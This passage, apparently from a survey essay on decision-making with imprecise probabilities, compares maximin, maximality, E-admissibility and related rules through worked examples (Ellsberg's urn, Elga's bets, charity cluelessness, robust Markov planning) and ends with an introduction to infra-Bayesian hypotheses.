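Every E-admissible option is maximal, because an option that is best under some distribution can't have a rival that beats it under all of them. Every maximal option survives interval dominance, because a rival whose lowest expectation is above the option's highest would beat it under every distribution. The maximax choice is always E-admissible, because it is best under the distribution that gives it its highest expectation. The maximin choice is always maximal, because a rival that beat it under every distribution would also have a higher lowest expectation, but it need not be E-admissible, as C shows.

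The disagreement about C disappears if the agent can divide its stake. Suppose it takes 7/17 of A and 10/17 of B. The agent receives 10 × 7/17 if it rains and 7 × 10/17 if it stays dry. Both are about 4.12, which is more than C guarantees. Maximality and E-admissibility then both reject C, and maximin selects this mixture. Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when the agent can mix its options freely or has only two options.

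An agent that can't divide its stake could instead draw lots, choosing A with probability 7/17 and B with probability 10/17. Its expected payoff before the draw is again 4.12 in any weather. But after the draw it holds either A or B, and a maximin agent would then prefer C, so the draw has to be analysed as part of a sequence of choices.

Without mixtures, maximality permits C and E-admissibility rejects it. Yet the agent prefers neither A nor B to C, and may take C when only one of them is offered alongside it. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, grants that the main fault of maximality is that it permits options that no distribution ranks first. In its favour, maximality ranks one option above another only when every distribution does. E-admissibility seems to have the better case when stakes are divisible, because the agent can then choose a mixture of A and B that every distribution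 ranks above C. When stakes aren't divisible, C is the only option that protects the agent in both kinds of weather, and it is hard to see why wanting that protection would be irrational.

### What the axioms assume and deliver

Economists justify such rules by listing conditions on preferences and proving that an agent satisfies them exactly when it follows the rule. The two main results of this kind both allow an agent to mix options by a lottery with known chances. Both require preferences to be transitive and continuous, and to favour an option that is at least as good in every outcome. They part over two further conditions:

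- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Independence: if the agent prefers $f$ to $g$, it also prefers a mixture of $f$ and $h$ to the same mixture of $g$ and $h$, for any third option $h$.

In *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler keep completeness but require independence only when $h$ is a sure thing. They add uncertainty aversion, which means that an agent indifferent between two options likes an even mixture of them at least as much as either. An agent that meets these conditions ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed convex set of distributions. Its preferences determine the set uniquely and its utilities up to the choice of a zero and a unit.

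The weather example shows why full independence must be dropped. A maximin agent prefers C to A because C's lowest expectation is 3.5 and A's is 3. Mixing each half and half with B reverses the preference, since the mixture with A has a lowest expectation of 3.95 and the mixture with C only 3.15. A and B pay off in opposite weather, so mixing them reduces the risk from the weather, which C does not have.

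*Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002, first circulated in 1986) keeps independence and drops completeness. The result is again a closed convex set of distributions, but the agent now prefers one option to another only when its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. Maximality is based on this preference. The agent has no preference between A and C, but is not indifferent between them either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a small improvement breaks a tie between options of equal value but need not settle a choice between incomparable ones. If C paid 3.6 instead of 3.5, this agent would still have no preference between it and A.

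An agent without a preference still has to do something, so Bewley adds an assumption of inertia, that the agent keeps what it has unless it prefers an alternative. An agent holding C will refuse to swap it for A or B. An agent holding A will keep it, and one holding D will swap it for A but not for C. Agents with the same beliefs and values can therefore end up with different options because they started with different ones. Bewley claims only that rationality permits inertia, not that it requires it, and suspects that this indeterminacy may be a real feature of economic life.

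Inertia also explains why people who disagree rarely bet. Two Bayesians who give rain probabilities of 0.45 and 0.65 should both accept a bet priced at 0.55. If they instead give intervals of 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.8, no price is acceptable to both. They would bet only if one person's lowest probability were above the other's highest.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (2010), by Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, joins the two theories by giving one agent two rankings. The first contains the preferences that the agent can convince others are right, and is incomplete. The second contains the choices that others can't convince the agent are wrong, and is complete because the agent has to decide. Two conditions connect the rankings. Consistency requires the second to include every preference in the first. Caution requires the agent to treat a sure option as at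 least as good as an uncertain one, unless it can show that the uncertain one is at least as good as the sure one.

Consistency and Caution together imply maximin. The agent can show that A is worth at least 3, its expectation at the lowest chance of rain. It can't show that A is worth any amount above 3, so by Caution it must rate each such amount at least as highly as A. A's value must therefore be 3, its lowest expectation. Gilboa and colleagues describe Caution as a much more demanding assumption than Consistency, and it is the source of all the pessimism in the rule. Without Caution, the second ranking can use a smaller set of distributions than the first, or even a single one.

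### What each rule costs to compute

To apply each rule, the agent must solve linear programs that compute natural extension. Troffaes counts how many are needed for interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2019) reduces the number needed for maximality. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2021) gives the number for maximin and maximax and looks for ways to solve each program faster.

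| Rule | Programs for $k$ options | Programs for 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin or maximax | $k$ | 100 |
| Interval dominance | $2k-1$ | 199 |
| Maximality, checking every pair | $k(k-1)$ | 9,900 |
| Maximality, after sorting | $k-1$ to $k(k-1)/2$ | 99 to 4,950 |
| E-admissibility | $k$, with about $k$ extra constraints in each | 100 larger programs |

Maximin needs the lowest expectation of each option, and interval dominance then needs the highest expectation of every option except the maximin one, which is certain to survive. Maximality compares options in pairs. The 2019 algorithm first finds one distribution in the credal set and sorts the options by their expectations under it. An option can lose only to one that ranks above it, so at least half of the comparisons are unnecessary. For E-admissibility, each program searches for a distribution in the set under which the option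 does at least as well as every rival. Finding all the E-admissible mixtures is much harder. According to Troffaes, the known method could need as many as $k!$ programs for $k$ options, or over 3.6 million for ten.

The newer algorithms also stop early. They solve both forms of natural extension together, searching for a worst distribution and a best hedge, so at each stage they have an upper and a lower bound on the answer. To decide whether A beats D, an agent needs only the sign of the lowest expected value of A minus D, so it can stop as soon as both bounds have the same sign. Troffaes had suggested running interval dominance first as a quick filter. In the 2019 benchmarks, this helped a rival method that solves one large program per option, but it didn't help the new algorithm, which was the fastest in every scenario without the filter. The 2021 algorithms for maximin, maximax and interval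 dominance beat the standard ones unless the agent had stated many more prices than there were options and outcomes.

These counts don't measure the size of each program. For a plan with 300 steps, even one program over all the trajectories is far too large, whichever rule the agent follows. When an imprecise Markov chain lets the agent use the backward recursion instead, comparing two options is as easy as bounding the expected payoff of one, because the difference between two payoffs that build up day by day also builds up day by day.

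### Is maximin too pessimistic?

Maximin judges each option by only one distribution. Suppose A's prize for rain rises from 10 to 11.67. Its lowest expectation is now 3.5, the same as C's, so a maximin agent is indifferent between them. Yet A has a higher expectation than C under every distribution except the one with the lowest chance of rain, where they tie. At the highest chance of rain, A is better by 3.5 units.

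At the original prize, switching from C to A could raise the agent's expectation by up to 2.5 or lower it by up to 0.5. A is also better over five sixths of the interval for rain, but this is a weaker argument for switching because it assumes that equal lengths of the interval are equally probable, which the evidence doesn't support.

Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge the complaint and reply that the set in the 1989 theory comes from the agent's choices, so it need not contain every distribution that the evidence allows. An agent whose evidence allows any chance of rain from 0.3 to 0.6 might choose as if the range were 0.36 to 0.6, and would then value A at 3.6 and pick it over C. A smaller set can make maximin as much less cautious as one likes, but the set then no longer describes belief alone, and an observer can't tell how much of its size is due to the agent's evidence and how much to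 its caution.

One compromise scores each option by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expectations. In the weather example, this selects A unless the lowest expectation gets more than 5/6 of the weight. The evidence about rain doesn't determine the weight either.

The argument for maximin is stronger where a bad decision does great harm and data are scarce. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) applies it to neural network classifiers. For each new case, the method estimates the class probabilities from similar cases in the training data. It then builds a credal set from all the distributions that fit those similar cases at least some fraction $\alpha$ as well as the best estimate does. The set is wider where the training data contain fewer similar cases.

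Suppose a treatment gains one unit if it works and loses four if it harms the patient, while doing nothing gains zero. The treatment is worth giving if the chance of harm is below 0.2. So far it has harmed one in ten similar patients, and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

| Similar patients | Chance of harm | Expected gain from treatment | Maximin | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 to 0.40 | −1.02 to 0.98 | Do nothing | Either |
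| 100 | 0.048 to 0.18 | 0.12 to 0.76 | Treat | Treat |

An agent using the single best estimate, 0.1, would treat in both cases. The choice of rule affects the decision with ten patients but not with a hundred.

Löhr and colleagues combine this caution about probabilities with caution about outcomes. A common measure of risk averages only the worst losses, such as the worst 5%, so a forecaster who minimises it cares only about losses above some threshold. This changes the best prediction even when the probabilities are known. In one of their examples, two classes have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A forecaster minimising the average of a standard penalty should report those probabilities, but one who cares only about penalties above 0.5 should report about 0.61 and 0.39. Their rule chooses the prediction whose expected loss above the threshold is lowest under the worst distribution in the credal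 set.

They tested it on classification, on data unlike the training data, and in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. It reliably avoided catastrophic decisions with little loss in average performance. This is good practical evidence that planning for the worst distribution need not make typical results much worse when data determine the set. But someone still has to choose $\alpha$. At 1, the set contains only the best estimate, so no caution about probabilities remains. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the set grows to include every distribution, and the rule depends only on the worst possible outcome. Gilboa and colleagues make a similar point about evidence in general when they compare deciding what counts as hard evidence to choosing a significance level in statistics.

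### Do the permissive rules permit too much?

Under maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance, enlarging the credal set never rules out an option that was permitted before, and a wide enough set may rule out almost nothing. Mogensen's main example is a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and in 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the foundation spends between $757 and $3,197 for each outcome as good as saving a young child's life. Someone who wants only to do the most good would seem obliged to fund the nets.

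But saving lives also has indirect effects. It may raise or lower the future population, and it isn't clear which would be better. Private money for nets may also change how local governments behave. These effects could continue for as long as there are people, and their total could be far larger than the direct benefit. Mogensen argues that no exact probabilities for them are reasonable, and that in a reasonable credal set some distributions may favour one charity and others the other. Maximality then permits a donation to either.

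Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct benefit of the nets is 10 units greater, and the expected difference in indirect effects is anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000. The total difference is then anywhere from −990 to 1,010, so the known benefit doesn't determine which donation is better. Indirect effects matter only if they differ between the donations. If both had the same unknown effect on the far future, it would cancel, as the unknown correlations did in the museum's two bets, and the nets would be better by 10 units.

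Switching to a different decision rule doesn't help much here. With two options, E-admissibility agrees with maximality, and interval dominance is at least as permissive. Maximin would usually give an answer, but only by comparing the worst long-run future after one donation with the worst after the other. These worst cases lie at the edges of the credal set, where the agent has the least reason to trust its model.

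Anthony DiGiovanni, who had defended imprecise beliefs about the far future in 2025, pressed a more general conclusion the next year. The argument of DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, has three premises:

- To prefer one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
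- If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no such reason, and the two actions are incomparable.
- Our understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse, partly because there are important possibilities we haven't thought of.

It follows that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another. DiGiovanni still allows other considerations to guide a choice, such as rules against dishonesty or concern for the people around us.

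One reply is that unknown effects cancel out because we have no idea which way they point. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction doesn't make the expected value exactly zero, and that discovering one new consequence would change our beliefs about those still undiscovered. The exact value matters in the charity example, where the nets win by 10 if the difference in indirect effects is zero but lose if it is −11, a tiny change in an interval 2,000 units wide.

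Another critic, Ngo, objects that the argument proves too much, because people also have incomplete models and overlook possibilities in everyday decisions, yet they aren't clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni replies that actions become incomparable only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. In everyday matters we usually understand the mechanisms or have a record of success, but we have neither for the far future, where new considerations have repeatedly reversed earlier conclusions. This distinguishes the two cases, but people can reasonably disagree about which one a given decision belongs to.

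Others reject the conclusion because they think some actions are so obviously better for the world that any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni lists Chappell and Mogensen among them, and replies that nobody can simply see the sum of an action's consequences, so an intuition about that sum is no more reliable than our beliefs about its parts. *A case for ignoring unawareness* disputes the first premise. It argues that an agent can have reasons based on consequences for preferring an action whose expected value isn't higher under every distribution, especially once practical considerations count.

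The complaint that maximality and E-admissibility are too permissive is about the width of the credal set. When the nets' expected advantage ranges from −990 to 1,010, the distributions disagree about which option is better, so a rule that gives a firm answer must rely on something else, such as the worst case, a chosen weight or the agent's starting position. If research narrowed the expected difference in indirect effects to between −9 and 9, the nets would be better by at least 1 unit under every distribution, and both maximality and E-admissibility would require choosing them.

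## Sequences of choices

The rules in the last section compare options available at the same moment. An agent with a credal set that follows one of these rules may make a series of choices that are each sensible on their own but that it would have rejected as a package. It may miss a certain gain, abandon its own best plan or pay to avoid free information. None of this can happen to an agent that has a single distribution, updates it by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility.

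### Two bets that can't lose together

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes two bets on opposite sides of an uncertain question. Suppose the question is whether a coin of unknown bias will land heads, with a chance between 0.1 and 0.8.

| Deal | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Lowest expectation | Highest expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept A only | −10 | 15 | −5 | 12.5 |
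| Accept B only | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Someone offers the agent bet A and, as soon as it has decided, bet B. The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming and that its opinion of the coin won't change in between. If it applies maximin to each bet separately, it refuses both, because each has a negative lowest expectation. It gains nothing, although accepting both would have earned 5 units for certain.

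An agent with an exact probability for heads can't make this mistake. It accepts A if the probability is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. Elga argues that no rule for acting on imprecise probabilities is acceptable, and concludes that perfect rationality requires exact ones. An agent could avoid refusing both bets by acting on the midpoint of its interval, 0.45. But it would then value a ticket that pays $100 on heads at exactly $45, which is as arbitrary as the exact probability it wanted to avoid. Alternatively, the agent could narrow its interval to fit each choice it makes, so that refusing A would leave it with an interval from 0.6 to 0.8 and a good reason to accept B. But then someone who happens to put on a rain poncho would have to become confident that it will rain.

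Elga originally counted maximin among the rules that allow an agent to refuse both bets, but withdrew this claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), crediting Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the correction. A maximin agent that foresees its own later choice can reason backwards from it. If it already holds A, adding B replaces a lowest expectation of −5 with a certain gain of 5, so it will accept B. If it has refused A, it will refuse B too. Accepting A therefore leads to a gain of 5 and refusing A leads to 0, so it accepts A. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that such an agent never refuses both bets, whatever its interval for heads. The proof assumes that the agent remembers its first choice and expects to follow maximin at the second.

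This protection depends on the agent knowing about B before deciding on A. Otherwise, a maximin agent will refuse both bets, while an agent with an exact probability will still accept at least one. Elga's example assumes the agent has this knowledge, but in ordinary life offers often come without warning.

Chandler also shows that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance permit the agent to refuse both bets even with foresight. These rules don't require the agent to use the same distribution for both decisions, so it can refuse A, which is a bad bet if the chance of heads is 0.8, and also refuse B, which is a bad bet if the chance is 0.1. Levi accepted this consequence and saw no obligation to use the same distribution for both. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia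 of Philosophy, they think that a legitimate rule may permit refusing both bets, and that Elga's argument, if valid, would also show that no two goods are ever incommensurable.

### Changing one's mind about an urn

Foresight helps less when the agent learns something between choices. Ellsberg's urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a marble and will tell the agent whether it is yellow. If it is yellow, the agent receives one unit whatever it does. If not, the agent chooses between a bet that pays one unit if the marble is red and a bet that pays one unit if it is blue.

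| Plan if the marble isn't yellow | Colours that pay | Chance of winning, before the news | Chance of winning, after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | Red, yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Bet on blue | Blue, yellow | 2/3 exactly | 0 to 2/3 |

Before the news, maximin favours the plan to bet on blue, by 2/3 to 1/3. After hearing "not yellow", the same agent prefers to bet on red, by 1/3 to 0. At the start, the payment for yellow protected the agent against a shortage of blue marbles, since fewer blue marbles would mean more yellow ones, but the news rules out that payment.

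An agent is dynamically consistent if it later wants to carry out the plan it judged best at the start. This agent is not, and a trader can exploit that. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays one unit on blue or yellow. Once the agent knows whether the marble is yellow, the trader offers to exchange the ticket for one that pays only on yellow, plus 0.01 units in cash. If the marble is yellow, both tickets pay one unit, so the agent gains the cash by exchanging. If it isn't, the agent's ticket is now a bet on blue with a lowest expectation of 0, so the agent prefers the cash. It therefore accepts either way. Judged from the start, it has exchanged an exact expectation of 2/3 for one that could be as low as 0.01.

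The agent comes out slightly ahead if the marble is red or yellow, so the exchange isn't a sure loss. But the agent could have predicted the whole episode, and would have paid almost 2/3 of a unit at the start to keep the trader away.

Under maximality there is no reversal. Betting on blue is the better plan if the urn holds more than thirty blue marbles, and betting on red is better if it holds fewer. This is true before and after the news, so the agent has no preference between the two plans at either time.

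### Paying not to look

Looking at White's fair coin, which has a proposition X on one side and its negation on the other, dilates the probability of heads, and this gives a maximin agent a reason to avoid the evidence. Suppose the agent can choose between a bet that pays 1 unit on heads and a certain 0.4 units. Without looking, it takes the bet, which is worth 0.5. If it looks, the bet's lowest expectation is 0 whichever side shows, so it takes the 0.4. An agent that foresees this would pay up to 0.1 units not to look.

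I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with a single distribution never has such a reason. Let $v(a,e)$ be the expected payoff of action $a$ given the news $e$. An agent that learns the news before acting can expect the left-hand side of this inequality, and one that acts without it can expect the right-hand side:

$$\sum_e p(e)\,\max_a v(a,e)\ \ \ge\ \ \max_a\,\sum_e p(e)\,v(a,e)$$

The left-hand side can't be smaller, because an agent that has heard the news can always take the action it would have taken anyway.

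Good's theorem applies to every distribution in the maximin agent's set, so under each one looking has at least as high an expectation as not looking. Someone who gives X a probability of 0.9, for example, would look, bet on heads if "X" shows and otherwise take the 0.4, with an expectation of 0.65. Yet the maximin agent would pay not to look. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) explains this by comparing the set to a committee. A member who thinks X is likely would want to look only if that member could also make the choice that follows. But the committee will make that choice, and under maximin it will take the 0.4 whatever it sees.

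The problem can arise without dilation. Bradley and Steele describe a construction of Seidenfeld's that makes an agent avoid information whenever mixing two options with a third reverses its preference between them. The weather example in the last section had such a reversal. The agent preferred C, a certain 3.5, to A, the bet on rain, but its preference reversed when each was mixed half and half with B, the bet on dry weather.

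Suppose a fair coin determines whether the agent gets B or may choose between A and C. If the agent must choose before the toss, it picks A, and the arrangement has a lowest expectation of 3.95. If it chooses after the toss, it picks C, and the lowest expectation is only 3.15. The agent would therefore pay up to 0.8 to choose before seeing how the coin landed, although the coin reveals nothing about the weather.

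Bradley and Steele prove that a suitable version of maximality may permit an agent to pay for ignorance but never requires it. In the case of White's coin, the agent may take either the bet or the 0.4 after looking. Under the distribution that gives X a probability of 0.9, looking could therefore be worth anything from 0.25 to 0.65, depending on what the agent goes on to do, while paying 0.05 not to look is worth 0.45. Their rule rejects looking only if, under every distribution, the best possible value of looking is below the value of not looking. That can't happen, because the rule always permits the choices that are best under a given distribution after the news, and by Good's theorem those choices make looking at least as good as not looking under that distribution.

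The guarantee is weaker than Good's, since the agent may still pay the 0.05. Bradley and Steele think an imprecise agent can't do better. They prefer a rule that sometimes permits avoiding evidence over one, like maximin, that sometimes requires avoiding it.

### Sticking to a plan

An agent could choose a complete plan at the start and then carry it out, whatever it would prefer later. For a maximin agent, this gives the best possible guarantee in all three problems:

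| Problem | One choice at a time, without foresight | With foresight, but unable to commit | Choosing a plan and keeping to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elga's bets | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Ellsberg's urn | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| White's coin, if the agent has to look | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The figures are lowest expectations, judged at the start. To keep to the plan, the agent must act against its current preference. In the urn example, it must bet on blue after hearing "not yellow", although a bet on red now has the higher lowest expectation.

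Elga objects to plans of this kind with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. She must decide whether to accept bet B, in one case after refusing bet A and in another without ever having been offered A. Her beliefs and the possible gains and losses from B are the same in both cases, so rationality can't require her to accept B in only one of them. Elga says a rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors, unless Sally minds breaking plans.

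Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, make a similar complaint about sunk costs, meaning money already spent that can't be recovered. Suppose that yellow pays one unit in Ellsberg's urn only if the agent has paid a small fee beforehand. If it has paid, the best maximin plan is to bet on blue after "not yellow". If it hasn't, yellow pays nothing, and the best plan is to bet on red, which has a worst-case expected payoff of 1/3, compared with 0 for blue. An agent that keeps to its plan will therefore bet differently after "not yellow" depending on whether it paid the fee, even though the remaining bets are the same.

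Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude from this that Ellsberg's preferences aren't rational. They use a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, which says that a rational agent doesn't regret its choices when someone explains them. They think few people would pass if the explanation included the sunk cost. An agent with Ellsberg's preferences can avoid this problem by refusing information or by letting its tastes affect how it updates its beliefs, but they consider these responses no better.

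The agent would also bet on blue if it had been given the payment for yellow as a present, so the fee itself doesn't matter. An agent that keeps to its plan cares about what it would have received had the marble been yellow, because that payment was part of a hedge. Whether this is reasonable depends on whether the agent should judge the whole plan or only what can still happen. Under the infra-Bayesian update rule, the agent judges the whole plan.

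The charge that these agents dislike information also looks weaker once they can plan ahead. In the example of White's coin, the maximin agent would pay 0.1 to stay ignorant because that is its only way to commit to the bet. If it could bind itself to the bet in some other way, it would be willing to look if looking were free.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that theories of ambiguity aversion haven't explained Ellsberg's choices as rational. Nehring thinks a rational agent should aim for robust choices and, because robustness depends on the context, can legitimately break the usual conditions of consistent choice.

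If an agent follows maximality and its plan was permitted at the start, it can always complete the plan without acting against a preference, provided that every distribution gave a positive probability to the news it hears along the way. If a change of course were better under every distribution after the news, a plan that included that change from the start would also have been better under every distribution, and the original plan would not have been permitted. The same argument works for E-admissibility, using the one distribution under which the plan was best.

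This agent can avoid refusing both of Elga's bets by remembering what it has turned down. At the start, maximality excludes the plan to refuse both, which is worse by 5 than accepting both. If the agent refuses A, it should then accept B, because refusing B too would complete the excluded plan. Sally could still ask why her earlier refusal should matter. But under maximality she has no preference between accepting and refusing B, so she can follow this rule without acting against a preference. A maximin agent that has refused A strictly prefers to refuse B as well, so it would have to override that preference to follow the rule.

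The agent also has to know which plans it may still complete, and their number grows quickly. With ten yes-or-no observations and two possible actions after each, there are $2^{2046}$ plans. An agent that can't store a joint distribution can't list these plans either, so it can use this remedy only for short sequences or problems with a simple structure.

### What information is worth to a maximin agent

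Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, measures the value of information to a maximin agent that chooses its policy in advance as the increase in the lowest expectation the agent can guarantee if its action may depend on the news. The value can't be negative if the agent may also choose a policy that ignores the news. For White's coin it is zero, because the best policy is to take the bet whichever side shows. If the agent had to take the bet after one side and the 0.4 after the other, its lowest expectation would be 0.2, and the value would be −0.3.

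Being free to ignore the news isn't enough if the agent chooses after hearing it. The agent that paid not to look at White's coin could have looked and still taken the bet, but it knew that after looking it would no longer want to.

Information can also be worth more to a maximin agent than to any agent with a single distribution from the same set. Iskandar gives an example with two possible states and two strategies. Each strategy gains 1 in its own state and loses 1 in the other, and nothing is known about which state is true. Without information, a maximin agent can guarantee only −1. With perfect information it is certain of 1, so the information is worth 2. For an agent with an exact probability, the information is worth at most 1, and it reaches that value only when the states are equally likely. The maximin agent values the information more because it judges each strategy by a different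 worst case. If it could choose between the strategies by tossing a fair coin, it could guarantee 0 without information, and the information would be worth only 1.

Researchers who use a single distribution to decide whether a study is worth its cost may therefore get a misleading answer. Iskandar illustrates this with a published model of chemotherapy side effects. The model compares standard care with a treatment that makes hospital admission less likely but costs more. Combining three estimates of the treatment's effect, two of the baseline risk and two of hospital mortality gives twelve distributions, and the credal set contains all their weighted averages.

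| How the model values perfect information | Value per patient |
|---|---|
| Reference distribution | £329 |
| Lowest value for any distribution in the set | £84 |
| Highest value among the original twelve | £349 |
| Highest value for any distribution in the set | £514 |
| Value to a maximin agent | £189 |

Under the distribution that gives £514, the two options have equal expectations, which is when learning the truth is most useful. That distribution is a weighted average of two of the original twelve, so checking only the twelve would miss it. If a research programme had to be worth at least £250 per patient, it would qualify under the reference distribution. The whole set would leave the question open, and a maximin agent would decline the programme. The set also leaves the choice of treatment open, since the new treatment has the higher expectation under some distributions and standard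 care does under others.

### Making the set rectangular

A maximin agent can be dynamically consistent without making promises if its credal set is rectangular. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, consider an agent that follows maximin after every possible history. They call the agent dynamically consistent if, whenever two plans have the same consequences now and it will rank the first at least as high as the second whatever it learns next, it already ranks the first at least as high. They prove that, if every possible observation has positive probability, the agent is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule.

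One direction follows from the backward recursion for rectangular sets. A plan's value today is the lowest expectation of its value after the next observation. Raising those later values can't lower today's value, so if one plan will be at least as good as another after every observation, it is at least as good now.

The trader's exchange shows why the condition fails for sets that aren't rectangular. For any such set, some payoff's lowest expectation today is higher than the value the recursion gives it. A replacement payoff can pay, after each observation, whatever the original would then be worth. The agent is indifferent between the two after every observation, but today it strictly prefers the original. In Ellsberg's urn, the original was the ticket on blue or yellow, and the replacement was the ticket on yellow alone.

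An agent whose set isn't rectangular can enlarge it to the smallest rectangular set that contains it. In the urn, the chance that the marble isn't yellow is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of red given "not yellow" is also between 1/3 and 1. A rectangular set must allow every combination of these, so the chance of red now ranges from 1/9 to 1. The enlarged set no longer reflects the agent's knowledge that thirty of the ninety marbles are red.

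The enlarged set makes the agent consistent by changing its original plan. At the start, betting on blue now has a lowest expectation of 0, while betting on red still has 1/3, so the agent chooses red and keeps to it. It also loses one of Ellsberg's preferences, because it would now rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "blue or yellow", even though sixty of the marbles are blue or yellow.

The other examples change in the same way. For White's coin, the rectangular set allows any chance of heads even before the agent looks. It no longer reflects the fact that the coin is fair, so the agent takes the 0.4 at once. In the weather example, the enlarged set allows rain to be likely after tails and unlikely after heads, so the agent no longer treats A and B as a hedge against the same weather. The arrangement with A is now worth 2.9 and the one with C is worth 3.15, so the agent names C both before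 and after the toss.

Whether a set needs enlarging depends on what the agent will learn and in what order. If it first learned whether the marble was red, the original urn belief would already be rectangular, because red has a chance of exactly 1/3 and the other marbles could be blue or yellow in any proportion. Epstein and Schneider take the order of information as given, so a set that makes an agent consistent for one sequence of observations may not do so for another.

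They accept that dynamic consistency may be limiting, but argue that a theory without it must explain how an agent resolves conflicts with its later self. Their position is strongest when the agent's evidence consists of separate judgments about each step, because its set is then already rectangular and consistency doesn't require it to give up any information. In the urn example, the agent's best evidence is about the overall count, and dynamic consistency requires it to give up some of what it knows.

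### Planning one step at a time

Rectangular sets also make planning much faster. A Markov decision process is a model of repeated choice in which the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. A robust Markov decision process gives a credal set for the next state in place of each exact distribution. Let $r(s,a,s')$ be the payoff for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$. With $n$ steps left, the highest lower expectation that the agent can secure is

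$$V_n(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{M}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+V_{n-1}(s')\big]$$

with $V_0=0$. The agent considers the worst distribution for each action and takes the action whose worst case is best.

The machine from the section on one-step beliefs works tomorrow with a chance of 0.8 to 0.9 if it works today, and 0.3 to 0.5 if it is broken today and the factory waits. Suppose the factory can also call an engineer to a broken machine for 0.45 units, which raises the chance to between 0.7 and 0.9. The factory earns one unit for each future day the machine works.

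| Days left | Machine working | Machine broken, wait | Machine broken, call the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

A repair is worth its price with two days left but not with one, because a machine that works tomorrow will probably work the day after too. The figure of 0.90 comes from a 0.7 chance of a working machine worth 1 + 0.80 and a 0.3 chance of a broken one worth 0.30, less the engineer's fee. The factory plans to call the engineer today if the machine is broken, but not tomorrow. It will still agree with this plan tomorrow, because it worked out today's values from tomorrow's.

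As with forecasting, the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of days. But the calculation allows the worst chances in every state to occur together, even if the factory's managers know they can't.

Using such knowledge can make the calculation intractable. For example, in a variation on the museum's critics, someone picks two critics at random, with some pairs more likely than others, and asks each in turn whether they recommend the exhibition. Each critic has a fixed but unknown chance of saying yes, anywhere from 0 to 1, and the verdicts are independent given those chances. The problem is to find the highest possible chance that the two critics disagree.

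With a rectangular set the answer is 1, because the second critic's chance of saying yes may depend on what the first one said. If the chances are fixed, two critics with chances $p$ and $q$ disagree with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. This is linear in each chance separately, so some combination of chances that are all 0 or 1 gives the highest overall probability of disagreement. Finding that combination means dividing the critics into two camps so that the chosen pair is as likely as possible to be split between them, which is the maximum cut problem again.

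The critics' example involves no choice of action, so without rectangularity, even finding the lowest expectation of one fixed plan can be hard. An agent that wants the best plan has to compare many plans.

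## Infra-Bayesian beliefs and their update rule

Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose hypotheses can't include the true environment. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy gives a computational reason why this may happen. An agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each must be easier to compute than the agent itself. If the world contains the agent, or another agent at least as complex, none of its hypotheses can describe the world completely.

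A Bayesian agent of this kind gives probability 1 to the world being simple enough for it to compute. Kosoy calls this a "dogmatic belief". No evidence can correct it, because conditioning never raises a probability of zero.

### Partial hypotheses

Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits could be anything. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to the even-numbered bits being 0. It can be true even if the odd-numbered bits come from a process that no computer could reproduce.

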